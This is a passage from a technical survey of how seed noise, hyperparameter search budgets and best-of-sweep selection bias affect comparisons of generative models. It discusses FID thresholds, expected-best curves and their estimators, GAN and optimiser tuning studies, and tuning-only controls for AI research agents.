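Dufour and colleagues give three thresholds. They call any gap below about 1.3% inconclusive in the abstract, use 2% in their advice to practitioners, and write in their discussion of model size that a gain below 3% to 4% needs several seeds before anyone reports it as real. The figures differ because 1.3% is the standard deviation of one run's score, and a comparison involves two runs. If both scores vary independently with that standard deviation, their difference has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.3% ≈ 1.84%, and 95% of the differences between two runs of the same recipe lie within 1.96 × 1.84% ≈ 3.6% of zero.

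| FID gap between two single runs | Chance of a gap at least this large with no real difference |
|---|---|
| 1.3% | 48% |
| 2% | 28% |
| 3% | 10% |
| 3.6% | 5% |
| 4% | 3% |

The 2% rule is a quick way to dismiss small gaps, but larger gaps can still be due to chance, since more than a quarter of comparisons between identical recipes would show a gap above 2%. With *N* training seeds for each method, the 95% threshold falls to 3.6%/√*N*, which is 1.6% for five seeds and 0.7% for 25.

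Dufour and colleagues also offer an online calculator that gives a 95% interval for any FID. The interval describes the uncertainty in one method's score, about ±2.5% for a single run. Two scores can therefore each lie outside the other's interval without being reliably different. At an FID of 15, the interval for one run is ±0.38. By their formula, 15 seeds are enough to narrow this to under ±0.1 (they recommend 25), but detecting a gap of 0.1 between two methods takes about 30 seeds for each.

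These thresholds apply to SiT on ImageNet, and they differ even within that family. The spread at 2 million steps implies a threshold of 2.1% for the smallest model and 4.8% for SiT-L. The thresholds may not hold for a GAN whose runs occasionally fail.

In *Learning When to Denoise*, the new model with guidance had a mean FID of 1.023 over three sampling seeds, against 1.056 for an existing model. All three of the new model's scores were lower, so the new checkpoint is very probably better than the old one. Whether the new recipe is better is less clear, because that depends on how much FID varies between training runs. If it varies by 1.3%, a gap of 3.1% would arise by chance about 9% of the time, but if it varies by 0.67%, as in SiT with tuned guidance, the chance is about 0.1%. Without guidance the gap was 8% (2.404 against 2.614), which is convincing under either assumption.

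### Lucky seeds and equivalent learning rates

A difference of a few per cent in FID can correspond to a much larger percentage saving in training time, because FID improves slowly late in training. Among about 20 to 25 seeds, Dufour and colleagues measured how much sooner the luckiest seed reached the FID that the unluckiest had after 2 million steps. For the smallest models, the luckiest seed was about 1.2 times as fast. For SiT-XL, the main text gives a factor of 2.0, or half the compute, although a table in the appendix gives 1.82. These factors compare the extremes of a large group, and two seeds picked at random would usually differ by much less. Still, if a paper reports training 1.3 times as fast based on one seed, luck could explain the difference.

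Seed noise also limits how precisely a search can find the best learning rate. Dufour and colleagues tried ten rates between 0.00005 and 0.0005, with ten seeds per rate, for all four model sizes. With tuned guidance, the best rate was between 0.00023 and 0.0003, but the rates on either side gave FIDs within the range of its own seeds. Each rate was about 1.29 times the one before, so these three rates span a factor of 1.29² ≈ 1.7, and which of them comes out best is mostly chance.

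Without guidance, FID kept improving up to the highest rate, 0.0005. At that rate, three of the ten SiT-S runs and one of the ten SiT-XL runs failed, with FIDs above 300 for SiT-S. Dufour and colleagues left the failed SiT-S runs out of their curve and reported them separately. Diffusion models can therefore have the same problem as GANs when a search pushes them to the edge of stability. At a failure rate of 30%, the median of five runs would come from a successful run 84% of the time, so a search that used the median could easily choose the unstable rate.

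### Is the seed just another hyperparameter?

Taking the median over seeds treats the seed as noise. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, argues that this is a mistake for some purposes. Like the learning rate, the seed affects how good the trained model is, so a researcher who wants the best obtainable model should try several seeds and keep the one that does best on validation data. An average over seeds would then describe models that nobody intends to use. To compare whole families of models, Bethard argues, the researcher should vary all the hyperparameters, because varying only the seed covers too little of each family.

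Bethard classified 85 papers on language processing by how they used random seeds. Thirty-seven used them in ways he considers safe: choosing a model, combining several models, or measuring how sensitive a model is to the seed. The other 48 used them in ways he considers risky, half by using one fixed seed and half by comparing methods using score distributions in which only the seed varied.

His argument is sound when the product is a trained network. The best of Dufour and colleagues' 25 networks had a mean FID of 33.75, compared with 34.74 for the whole group. Most of that advantage comes from the network's weights, so anyone who downloads them will get it.

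It fails when the product is a method that other people will use in their own training, because a lucky seed does not carry over to a new run. Dufour and colleagues combined ten sets of initial weights with 15 draws of image order and training noise. The initial weights with the best average came first in only five of the 15 draws, and most of the ten ranked in the top three for at least one draw and in the bottom three for another. Rankings from different draws had an average pairwise correlation of 0.36. A good learning rate, by contrast, is still good when the image order changes, so it is worth publishing as part of a recipe.

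Choosing the seed well also takes a lot of compute. Seed rankings after 200,000 steps had a correlation of only 0.39 to 0.61 with those after 2 million, so stopping unpromising runs early would discard many of the best ones. Tuning the guidance scale also moved eight of the 25 networks by at least five places in the ranking.

Comparing a baseline with a modification by their best seeds not only introduces selection bias but also rewards erratic training. The best of five normally distributed scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations better than the mean. If a modification leaves the mean FID at 30 but doubles the standard deviation from 0.5 to 1, its best of five will average about 28.8, compared with 29.4 for the baseline, although a user who trains once can expect 30 from either.

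## How does the best score depend on the amount of tuning, and what is equal tuning?

The more settings a researcher tries, the better the best score tends to be, just as with trying more seeds. A best-of-sweep score therefore means little without the number of settings tried.

Suppose method A's FIDs over randomly chosen settings are normally distributed with mean 30 and standard deviation 1, and method B's are normally distributed with mean 32 and standard deviation 3. The table gives the average best FID for different search budgets.

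| Settings tried | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 30.0 | 29.4 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 28.5 | 27.8 |
| Method B | 32.0 | 30.3 | 29.5 | 28.9 | 27.4 | 25.3 |

A is better when the search tries up to three settings, and B is better when it tries four or more. A is more dependable, but B has more very good settings to find.

Unequal budgets make this worse. B leads A with five settings each (28.5 against 28.8) and with 50 each (25.3 against 27.8). If A gets 50 settings and B gets five, A appears to win (27.8 against 28.5). Even a method compared with itself can seem to improve, since B is 2.1 points better with 50 settings than with ten.

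### The expected-best curve

The *expected-best curve* plots the average best score against the search budget. If *h*₁, …, *h<sub>n</sub>* are settings drawn at random from method *m*'s search space, the curve is

$$E_n(m)=\mathbb{E}\left[\min\{M(m,h_1),\dots,M(m,h_n)\}\right].$$

Measuring this directly would mean repeating the whole search many times. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, showed how to estimate it from a single random search. After running *N* settings, the researcher treats the *N* scores as if they were the whole population and works out the average best of *n* draws from them, for each *n* up to *N*. With the FIDs sorted from best to worst, *x*₁ ≤ … ≤ *x<sub>N</sub>*, the estimate is

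$$\hat{E}_n=\sum_{i=1}^{N}x_i\left[\left(\frac{N-i+1}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{N-i}{N}\right)^n\right].$$

The bracket is the probability that *x<sub>i</sub>* is the best of the *n* draws. Its first term is the probability that no draw is better than *x<sub>i</sub>*, and its second term is the probability that every draw is worse. Dodge and colleagues wrote the formula for accuracy, where higher is better, so we reverse it here for FID, where lower is better. The estimate needs no extra training because it uses the scores already collected in the search.

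They found curves that cross in real searches. To sort sentences into five grades from very negative to very positive, they tried 50 random settings each for logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) and a convolutional neural network. Logistic regression had the better expected accuracy for up to ten settings, and the network was better beyond that. A second experiment measured the budget in training time and compared three ways of representing words. Simple fixed word vectors were best for budgets under two hours. Adding the outputs of ELMo, a pretrained language model, was best between about six hours and a day, and training ELMo further on the task was best with around ten days. An earlier paper had recommended leaving ELMo unchanged, which was right only for the middle budgets.

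### Drawing with or without replacement

Dodge and colleagues' formula draws with replacement, so it can pick the same setting twice. Suppose a search of four settings gives FIDs of 40, 34, 31 and 30, and the researcher wants the expected best of two. There are 16 equally likely ordered pairs. The best score is 30 in seven of them, 31 in five, 34 in three and 40 in one, so the estimate is

$$\frac{7\times30+5\times31+3\times34+1\times40}{16}\approx31.7.$$

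Four of these pairs contain one setting twice. Someone who can try only two settings would not train the same one twice, because the second run would give the same score. Among the six pairs of different settings, the best score is 30 in three, 31 in two and 34 in one, for an average of 31.0. Including the repeated pairs therefore makes the method look 0.7 points worse.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the original estimator is biased in this direction whenever *n* is above 1 and the scores vary. They proposed averaging over distinct sets of settings instead, which removes the bias. They also ran simulations comparing two text classifiers. The stronger one, a recurrent network called an LSTM, was harder to tune. With 25 settings per classifier, the original estimator on average put the weaker one ahead at budgets of 20 to 25. A method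 whose scores vary more tends to lose more from repeated draws, so the bias works against methods that are hard to tune.

However, the unbiased estimator can be the worse choice. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*. They simulated thousands of searches and found that the unbiased estimator varied more from one search to the next. The original estimator had a lower mean squared error, which counts both bias and variance. They then ran 100 settings for each of two real text classifiers and repeatedly drew smaller searches of 15 to 30 settings from the results. Using the unbiased estimator led to the wrong choice of classifier more often than using the original.

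That last comparison used the full budget, *n* = *N*. At that budget, the unbiased estimate is the best score observed, because the only set of *N* distinct settings is the whole search. The experiment is therefore also evidence against comparing raw best-of-sweep scores. The original estimator depends less on one exceptional result because it also gives some weight to the second-best and third-best settings.

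### How many runs a curve needs

The choice of estimator matters less than the number of runs. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) drew 25 search results for each of the text classifiers that Tang and colleagues had used. In one sample, the LSTM overtook the classifier it was compared with after 20 hyperparameter settings according to the original estimator, and after 13 according to the unbiased one. In another sample of the same size, it never did so under either estimator.

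The bootstrap, the usual way to show such uncertainty, fails here because resampling the observed scores can't produce a score better than the best of them. Tang and colleagues found that with 50 search results and a budget of 20, 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

Lourie and colleagues built confidence bands that do have the stated coverage. They start from bands around the distribution of a single setting's score, meaning the share of settings that score below each possible value. They then convert those bands into bands for the best of *k* settings. They also replaced the average best score with the median, because one extreme value can distort an average and because the median is easy to interpret: half of all searches do better and half do worse. The median best of *k* settings is the score that a fraction

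$$1-0.5^{1/k}$$

of all settings would beat. That is 50% for one setting, 16% for four and 6.7% for ten. Estimating the curve at ten settings therefore means locating the best 6.7% of the search space, which takes far more than ten runs. In their tests on one language model, the upper band remained informative for the first *k* settings only if the search contained about 6.25 × *k* runs, even at 80% confidence. A search of 48 runs thus supports claims about budgets of up to seven or eight.

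Large differences can still be clear with that much data. Lourie and colleagues ran 48 random settings each for DeBERTa, a language model, and its successor DeBERTaV3, and the two bands did not overlap at any budget where they were informative. Each search in Chen and colleagues' self-modulation study had only three or six settings, too few for a useful band around a single comparison. The study's strength came from repeating the comparison 32 times.

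Assumptions about the shape of the curve can reduce the number of runs. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, argued that the average score rises roughly as a quadratic function around the best setting, as the bottom of a bowl does. The settings that score better than *y* then fill an ellipsoid around the best one, and the share of the search space inside it is

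$$F(y)=\left(\frac{y-\alpha}{\beta-\alpha}\right)^{\gamma/2}.$$

Here α is the best possible score and β is the score at which the share reaches 100%. The exponent depends on γ, the *effective number of hyperparameters*, meaning the number of directions in which moving away from the best setting changes the score. If dropout hardly affects the score, for example, it adds nothing to γ. The full model also adds normally distributed noise to account for the random seed.

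They tested this on a small language model, a fine-tuned text classifier and an image classifier, with 1,024 settings each. The formula fitted the best 34% to 57% of the results. With it, 48 runs gave bands that extended beyond 48 settings, while bands without the assumption became useless after eight settings. However, the researcher has to judge by eye where the quadratic region begins. None of the three models was an image generator, and GANs that often fail may have a less regular surface.

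### The two large GAN studies

Lucic and colleagues plotted best FID against budget for GANs before Dodge and colleagues published their formula. They compared seven GAN variants, giving each the same architecture and 100 random settings on each of four data sets. The learning rate ranged from 0.00001 to 0.01, and one of Adam's constants from 0 to 1. The search also chose between one and five discriminator steps, switched batch normalisation on or off, and set one or two extra hyperparameters for some variants. To estimate the expected best FID at each smaller budget, they bootstrapped the 100 results, which approximates what Dodge and colleagues' formula calculates exactly. The curves therefore have the bias that Tang and colleagues described, though it is small for budgets far below 100.

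At low budgets, all the variants had a similar best FID. At higher budgets, a variant that scored worse at equal budgets could still beat a better one if its search was larger. Searching the hyperparameters at all often changed the FID more than switching variants did. The Wasserstein GAN, or WGAN, whose discriminator outputs an unrestricted number instead of a probability, had an FID of 154.5 on CIFAR-10 at its recommended settings with Adam and averaged 55.2 after the search.

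That average comes from the second stage of the study, in which Lucic and colleagues retrained each winning setting 50 times with new initial weights. The table gives the mean FID and standard deviation for each of five variants, excluding outlier runs, as they did.

| Variant | MNIST (digits) | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original minimax GAN | 9.8 ± 0.9 | 29.6 ± 1.6 | 72.7 ± 3.6 | 65.6 ± 4.2 |
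| Non-saturating GAN | 6.8 ± 0.5 | 26.5 ± 1.6 | 58.5 ± 1.9 | 55.0 ± 3.3 |
| WGAN | 6.7 ± 0.4 | 21.5 ± 1.6 | 55.2 ± 2.3 | 41.3 ± 2.0 |
| WGAN with gradient penalty | 20.3 ± 5.0 | 24.5 ± 2.1 | 55.8 ± 0.9 | 30.0 ± 1.0 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 22.9 ± 0.9 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 38.9 ± 0.9 |

Lucic and colleagues concluded that no variant was best everywhere, and found no evidence that any consistently outperformed the non-saturating GAN. The first conclusion is clearly right, since the gradient penalty gave the best result on faces and the worst of these five on digits. The second is harder to reconcile with the table, because WGAN matched the non-saturating GAN on MNIST and beat it on the other three data sets. The smallest of those gaps, 3.3 points on CIFAR-10, is nearly eight times its standard error.

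The retraining shows that the WGAN setting Lucic and colleagues found was better than the non-saturating one, but not how often another search of 100 settings would give the same result. In a second search, they narrowed the ranges based on the Fashion-MNIST results and tried 50 settings per variant. The narrow ranges carried over well to other data sets for the non-saturating GAN, but WGAN was more sensitive and seemed to need more tuning for each new data set. Someone who can run a full search on their own images would therefore have reason to prefer WGAN. Otherwise, the non-saturating GAN would be a safer choice.

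Kurach and colleagues drew similar curves for larger networks and for different ways of restraining the discriminator. Their search was not purely random, so they simulated a researcher who first tries settings from published papers and then continues with a sequential search. They scored each setting by its median FID over five seeds, and averaged the best score at each budget over 1,000 simulations.

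The gradient penalty needed at least six settings to get FID below 100, while spectral normalisation reached an even lower FID with only two. Kurach and colleagues found it hard to balance the strength of the gradient penalty against the loss. The penalty also slows each run, so the ratio of compute was larger than six to two. Kurach and colleagues recommended spectral normalisation for small budgets and adding a gradient penalty when more compute is available.

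In the self-modulation study, spectral normalisation nearly always had a lower tuned FID than the gradient penalty even though it had half the search budget, so a larger search cannot explain its lead.

### Four meanings of equal tuning

Researchers often write that they tuned all methods equally, but they can mean several things by it.

| What is equal | How researchers do it | What can still differ |
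|---|---|---|
| Number of settings | 100 random settings for each method | The cost of a run and the number of hyperparameters |
| Compute | The same processor-hours for each method | The quality of the code and the knowledge behind each search space |
| Search space | The same ranges for hyperparameters with the same name | How close each method's best setting is to the middle of the ranges |
| Chance to do well | Separate ranges, chosen by the same procedure | The effort and experience that went into choosing them |

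Giving each method the same number of settings is the simplest rule, and it is fair if every run takes about the same compute. If one of method B's runs takes three times as long as one of method A's, A can try three settings for each of B's with the same compute. B then has the better expected FID only once it has tried seven settings and A has tried 21, rather than at four settings each. Dodge and colleagues accounted for run time by multiplying the number of settings by each method's average training time. Equal compute is the better rule for someone with a fixed budget, although it also penalises a new method for slow code that somebody could later improve.

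A shared search space is neutral only if each hyperparameter means the same thing in both methods. This was not true of some LoRA variants, which needed learning rates at least 10 times lower than plain LoRA. The comparison also depends on the width of the space. If a researcher knew to leave out the worse half of method B's settings, the average FID of the remaining half would be 29.6, and B would beat A from the first setting tried. Lourie and colleagues acknowledged that this limits every comparison based on tuning effort, since a small enough search space makes any method easy to tune.

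Separate search spaces avoid the problem of mismatched ranges but rely more on the researcher's judgement. In *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) set each optimiser's final ranges from a preliminary search over wide ranges, then checked that its best setting was not near the edge of a range. In a few cases they repeated the preliminary search because they had chosen a range badly. They published both the initial and final ranges, but pointed out that the effort behind a search space is hard to measure, because even the first guess draws on years of experience with similar models.

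That experience amounts to a hidden search budget. Lucic and colleagues noted that other researchers had already tuned several popular GANs, which could make a comparison unfair to newer ones. If a baseline's published setting is the best of 50 that people have tried over the years, and a modification is tried with ten new settings, the baseline has an advantage of 2.1 points in the example of method B compared with itself. The bias can also favour the modification, if its inventors tried dozens of settings while developing it and copied the baseline's setting from an earlier paper. Counting only the runs in the final sweep would miss both kinds of advantage.

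### Should extra hyperparameters count against a method?

A modification often adds a hyperparameter, such as the strength of a new penalty. If each method is tuned by trying the same number of settings, the modified method has a larger space to search. Lucic and colleagues accepted that this favors simpler models and considered it fair because people who use the models face the same difficulty.

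Choi and colleagues came closer to the opposite view. They started from the fact that some optimisers contain others as special cases. Momentum updates the weights using a running average *m* of past gradients. Adam divides this average by a measure of each gradient's recent size:

$$\text{update}=-\,\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon}.$$

Here η is the learning rate, *v* is a running average of the squared gradients, and ε is a small constant, usually 0.00000001, that prevents division by zero. If ε is much larger than √*v*, the denominator is almost the same for every weight. With ε = 1, for example, weights with √*v* of 0.001 and 0.01 have denominators of 1.001 and 1.01. Adam then behaves like momentum with a learning rate of η/ε. Because a search can include large values of ε, fully tuned Adam cannot do worse than fully tuned momentum.

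Earlier comparisons had nevertheless found Adam worse than simpler optimisers. Choi and colleagues pointed out that those studies had tuned only the learning rate, and sometimes its schedule, and had left ε at its default. When they tuned every hyperparameter, including ε, with tens to hundreds of trials for each task, Adam and similar optimisers never did worse than momentum or plain gradient descent. They could also reproduce or reverse rankings from earlier papers by changing which hyperparameters they tuned and over what ranges. They therefore treated Adam with a fixed ε and Adam with a tuned ε as two different optimisers.

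Their argument concerns the right-hand end of the expected-best curve, where the search is large enough to find the special case, while Lucic and colleagues' argument concerns the left-hand end. Lourie and colleagues' formula lets us quantify the difference. If it holds, the gap between the median best score and the best possible score shrinks roughly in proportion to *k*<sup>−2/γ</sup>, where *k* is the number of settings and γ is the number of effective hyperparameters. Halving the gap takes twice as many settings with two effective hyperparameters, four times as many with four, and eight times as many with six.

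Suppose a baseline has two effective hyperparameters and a best possible FID of 28. A modification has four and a best possible FID of 27. For each, FID ranges from its best value to 10 points above it, and there is no seed noise.

| Settings tried | Baseline, median best FID | Modification, median best FID |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28.7 | 29.6 |
| 50 | 28.1 | 28.2 |
| 100 | 28.1 | 27.8 |

The modification is a full point better at its best setting, but a researcher would need to try more than 50 settings to have an even chance of seeing any benefit. Whether it is the better method depends on how many settings the user can try, and a single best-of-sweep score cannot show this dependence.

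A good default can remove much of the disadvantage of adding a hyperparameter. If the inventors of a modification publish a value that works on many data sets, other people can use it and search the same space as before. The fair comparison at small budgets then keeps that value fixed, provided that the inventors didn't choose it on the test data. Tuning a hyperparameter that has a good default may even waste compute. For DeBERTaV3, Lourie and colleagues compared a search over every hyperparameter with one that left the number of passes through the training data at its default of three. After adjusting for compute, they found weak evidence that keeping the default was better.

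The comparison of seven optimisers on diffusion tasks also put optimisers with additional hyperparameters at a disadvantage, because it gave every optimiser the same number of trials on a given task. The disadvantage was probably small with 50 or 100 trials and a sequential search, but it would probably have been larger with five trials each.

### Do scores or rankings settle first?

The largest direct test of how rankings change with the amount of tuning comes from reinforcement learning, where a program learns which actions to take. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, studied methods that learn from a fixed set of recorded actions, such as those of a person steering a robot arm. They trained 162,864 models with ten algorithms on 114 data sets, using nearly a million processor-hours. For most combinations of algorithm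 and data set, they tried about 200 hyperparameter settings.

They then asked how many settings a search needs to recover the full search's best score and its ranking of the algorithms. In continuous control, where an action is a set of numbers such as joint forces, most of the improvement in the best score came within 25 to 50 settings. The ranking took longer to settle, so a researcher could tune the models well and still rank the algorithms incorrectly. In discrete control, which here meant Atari games with a short list of possible moves, the ranking mostly settled within 10 to 25 settings, while the best scores kept improving throughout the search.

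The size of the gaps between algorithms probably explains much of this. In continuous control the leading algorithms had similar scores, so a small late improvement could move one past another. On Atari some of the gaps were large, and further tuning raised the scores without changing the order. Comparisons of two similar generative models are more often like the continuous-control case, because a modification usually changes FID by only a few per cent. Omi and colleagues suggest trying 25 to 50 settings as a practical compromise, but for close comparisons the evidence supports that number better for finding a good model than for ranking methods.

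The study used its full search as the reference, so agreement had to reach 100% at the full budget whether or not the final ranking was correct. It also gave the algorithms similar numbers of hyperparameter settings rather than equal compute. One of the algorithms that needed the least compute, which imitates only the most successful recorded attempts, still came first on Atari, and its lead would presumably be larger with equal compute.

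Tuning changed some established conclusions. When Omi and colleagues ran the original programs with published or recommended settings, the algorithm BCQ ranked above IQL on 49 shared data sets. After tuning, IQL ranked higher. Simple imitation had often been near the bottom of earlier rankings, but with tuning it moved to around the middle in continuous control.

Scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of 731 combinations of algorithm and data set. But among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal, so choosing between settings near the top of a sweep may be little more than choosing a lucky run.

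Omi and colleagues also checked whether the ranges were too narrow in a more informative way than looking at the single best setting. For each algorithm, they calculated the share of trials with at least one hyperparameter within 5% of the edge of its range, and compared this share between the best 10% of trials and all trials. If the best settings lie outside the ranges, good trials should gather at the edges. For most algorithms they did not, and the median difference was 0.1 percentage points. The largest excess was 4.8 points, for CQL, so its ranges may have been slightly too narrow.

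### Tuning the baseline as a control

If a modification was developed through many experiments, some of its improvement may come from tuning alone. A *tuning-only control* tests for this by searching the baseline's hyperparameters without making the modification. These controls matter more now that AI agents can run hundreds of experiments on a model and change its code and settings at the same time.

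*Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) compares an AI agent with a control, FLAML, which is a standard program for automatic tuning. The agent edited the code of a model that predicts properties of molecules, and improved its score on held-out data by 0.042 on a normalised scale. With the same family of models, the same input features and the same number of trials, FLAML improved the score by 0.006, about a seventh as much.

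Ordinary hyperparameter search therefore does not explain most of the agent's gain. But one of the agent's changes was training the model with several seeds and averaging the predictions, while FLAML returned a single model. Averaging reduces noise for almost any method, but it requires training several models, so the agent probably used more compute for the same number of trials. A baseline that also averaged over seeds might have closed part of the gap.

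Agents often mix tuning with other changes, so without a control their total gain doesn't show how much each change contributed. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, gave coding agents 12 hours and eight processors to improve the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks. The best agent's gain ranged from 1.1% to 64.4% across the benchmarks and was largest on PFDelta, which covers power flow in electricity grids. There the agent added a version of the evaluation metric to the training loss, raised the weight of an existing loss term from 0.1 to 0.3 and changed the learning-rate schedule. A search over the baseline's hyperparameters could have found the new weight, and perhaps the new schedule, but not the new loss term.

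The source of the gain is clearer on Mars-Bench, a set of tasks with images of Mars, where the best agent improved the score by 46.4%. The agent replaced the network that detects cones in the images with a different type of network, and the detection score rose from 16.5 to 30.4. A search over the old network's hyperparameters could not have found that change. Hyperparameter tuning was the most common type of change for all three agents whose runs Zhong and colleagues analysed in detail, but the number of changes of each type is a poor measure of how much that type contributed to the gains.

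## How much of a best-of-sweep score is luck?

In the invented example of eighteen runs, the modification's best run had an FID of 19. The other two seeds at the same setting gave 24 and 29, so anyone who retrains the model at that setting should expect a score well above 19. Searching lowers the best score partly by finding better settings, and that gain remains after retraining. The rest of the gain is *selection bias*, which comes from picking lucky runs and disappears after retraining.

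### The best of several equally good settings

Suppose *k* settings are equally good, with a true FID of μ, and each measured score differs from μ by independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation *s*. Any difference between their scores is then luck, and the lowest score equals μ plus the lowest of the *k* noise values, which is usually negative.

For *k* = 3 the average can be worked out by hand. Two such scores differ by 2*s*/√π ≈ 1.13*s* on average. Among three scores, the largest gap equals the sum of the two smaller gaps, so it is half the sum of all three, or 3 × 1.13*s*/2 ≈ 1.69*s* on average. By symmetry, the lowest score lies half that distance below μ, which is 0.85*s*. For any *k*, the average bias is *c<sub>k</sub>s*, with

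$$c_k=k\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,dx.$$

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a value drawn from it is below *x*. Any of the *k* settings can be the luckiest, and Φ(*x*)<sup>k−1</sup> is the probability that all the others are less lucky. If each score is the median of five seeds and the scores of single runs have standard deviation σ, then *s* is about 0.54σ.

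| Settings tried | Bias in units of *s* | Bias with medians of five seeds, in units of σ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 1.27 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.34 |

The bias grows slowly with the number of settings, only doubling between 6 settings and 100. The values in the table are upper limits, because the chosen setting can't be luckier than the luckiest one. The average bias therefore stays at or below *c<sub>k</sub>s* even when some settings are worse than others.

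Chen and colleagues' self-modulation study did not rerun the best setting with new seeds, so its reported median came from the same five seeds used to choose that setting. Most of the medians had standard errors below 3%. With a standard error of 3%, luck could lower a tuned FID by at most 2.5% with the three settings tried for spectral normalisation and 3.8% with the six tried for the gradient penalty. Both the baseline and the self-modulated model benefited from this luck, so it explains very little of a typical 12% gain.

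### How much of the gain is real?

If the settings' true scores also follow a normal distribution, with standard deviation τ, the measured scores have variance *s*² + τ². On average, luck then accounts for a share

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+\tau^2}$$

of the best setting's lead over the average setting. With *s* = 0.5 and τ = 3 FID points, the share is 3%. With *s* = τ it is half. A wide search therefore gains mostly real improvement at the start, when it rules out bad settings, and more luck later, when it picks among good ones. In Omi and colleagues' reinforcement-learning study, scores among the best quarter of settings varied about as much between seeds as between settings. By this rough formula, half of the winner's lead over the rest of that group would be luck.

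Only noise that differs between settings contributes to the bias from picking the best score. If every setting's score rises by the same amount, for example because all are compared with the same unusual set of real photographs, their ranking doesn't change. If the noise has correlation ρ between settings, the bias falls to *c<sub>k</sub>s*√(1 − ρ).

### When equal budgets do not cancel the bias

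If two methods each try *k* equally good settings, the expected difference between their best scores includes a false lead of *c<sub>k</sub>*(*s*<sub>modification</sub> − *s*<sub>baseline</sub>) for the modification. This is zero only if both methods are equally noisy. Both methods in the earlier pair average an FID of 30, with standard deviations of 0.5 for the baseline and 1 for the modification. With six settings each and medians of five seeds, the baseline's best score averages 29.66 and the modification's 29.32, so noise alone gives the modification a lead of 0.34 points. With 100 settings each, the lead grows to 0.67.

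Two methods with equally noisy scores can still have different amounts of bias. A method with three equally good settings gets the full bias of 0.85*s*, while a method with one good setting and two terrible ones gets almost none, because only the good setting can realistically score highest. A modification that makes the model less sensitive to its hyperparameters therefore increases the bias.

The normal formula does not apply to failed runs, because they make scores much worse but never much better. Failed runs can still distort the result of a search that uses medians, and more so than a single comparison. If every setting fails on 40% of seeds, a search over three settings has a 97% chance of including at least one whose median over five runs looks healthy, and a search over six almost always includes one. The tuned score then looks fine even though no setting is reliable.

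### Where image-generation papers take a best

Researchers can take a best at several stages, and much less of the gain is real at some of them than at others.

| What the researcher picks | Where luck comes in | What is real |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Training and sampling | The difference between good and bad settings |
| Training seed | Training and sampling | The quality of those particular weights, but not of the method |
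| Checkpoint | Fluctuations during training, and sampling | Avoiding a network that has got worse or collapsed |
| Guidance scale | Mostly sampling | Nearly all of a large gain |
| One of several FID calculations | Sampling | Nothing |
| Best row in a table of variants | All of the above | The difference between the variants |

Luck from several stages adds up. For models like those in Dufour and colleagues' study, the standard deviation of FID is about 1.3% between training runs and 0.4% between sets of generated images. Taking the best of six equally good settings, with one run each and the lowest of three FID calculations, would lower the reported FID by about 2%. A baseline trained and scored once would not get this reduction.

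Karras and colleagues' practice of reporting the lowest of three FID calculations goes back at least to *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022), by Karras, Aittala and two colleagues. They wanted to reduce the effect of random variation, which they put at about ±2%. The mean of the three would have done that better for the same compute. It is unbiased, and its standard deviation is 0.58*s*, against 0.75*s* for the minimum, where *s* is the standard deviation of a single calculation. If ±2% covers 95% of scores, *s* is about 1% and the minimum is 0.85% too low on average. With Dufour and colleagues' sampling noise of 0.4%, it would be 0.3% too low. Neither bias matters for the paper's main result on CIFAR-10, where FID fell from 2.48 to 1.79, but two of the final models scored 1.97 and 1.98, and taking the minimum could easily reverse a difference that small.

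The choice of checkpoint may have mattered more. The researchers saved a copy of the network after every 2.5 million training images, up to 200 million, and reported the copy with the lowest FID. If 20 of those 80 copies were about equally good, picking the one with the lowest FID would lower the reported FID by up to 1.87*s*, or 0.7% to 1.9%, unless they rescored the chosen copy with new images.

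A later paper from the same group, *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (2024), also reports the best of three evaluations. The method uses a second, weaker network for guidance. The group used a grid search, with roughly 30,000 evaluations in total, to choose the guidance weight, each network's averaging length, and the weaker network's size and training time. Sampling luck has a limited effect even in a search this large. With noise of 0.4%, the best of 1,000 equally good settings would look only 1.3% better than it is. By contrast, *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022), which Karras and Aittala co-wrote, gives means and standard deviations over ten evaluations when it measures how much FID varies for one generator.

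Recent papers still differ.

- *Training Denoising Models of Any Architecture Without Stored Images* (2026) follows the 2022 convention and reports the lowest FID of three sampling seeds, for both its new models and its conventionally trained ones. It uses the final checkpoint, except for one model that scored slightly better 20,000 steps earlier.
- *Inflationary Flows* (2024) compares its models with others by the best of three sets of 10,000 images.
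- *Ambient Dataloops* (2026) reports the mean and standard deviation over three sampling seeds, but for the checkpoint with the best mean. Averaging reduces the noise that the choice can exploit without removing the bias.
- *Modeling Score Approximation Errors in Diffusion Models via Forward SPDEs* (2026) reports the mean and standard deviation over five evaluations.

A reader who compares a lowest-of-three score from one paper with a mean from another gives the first a head start of 0.85*s*.

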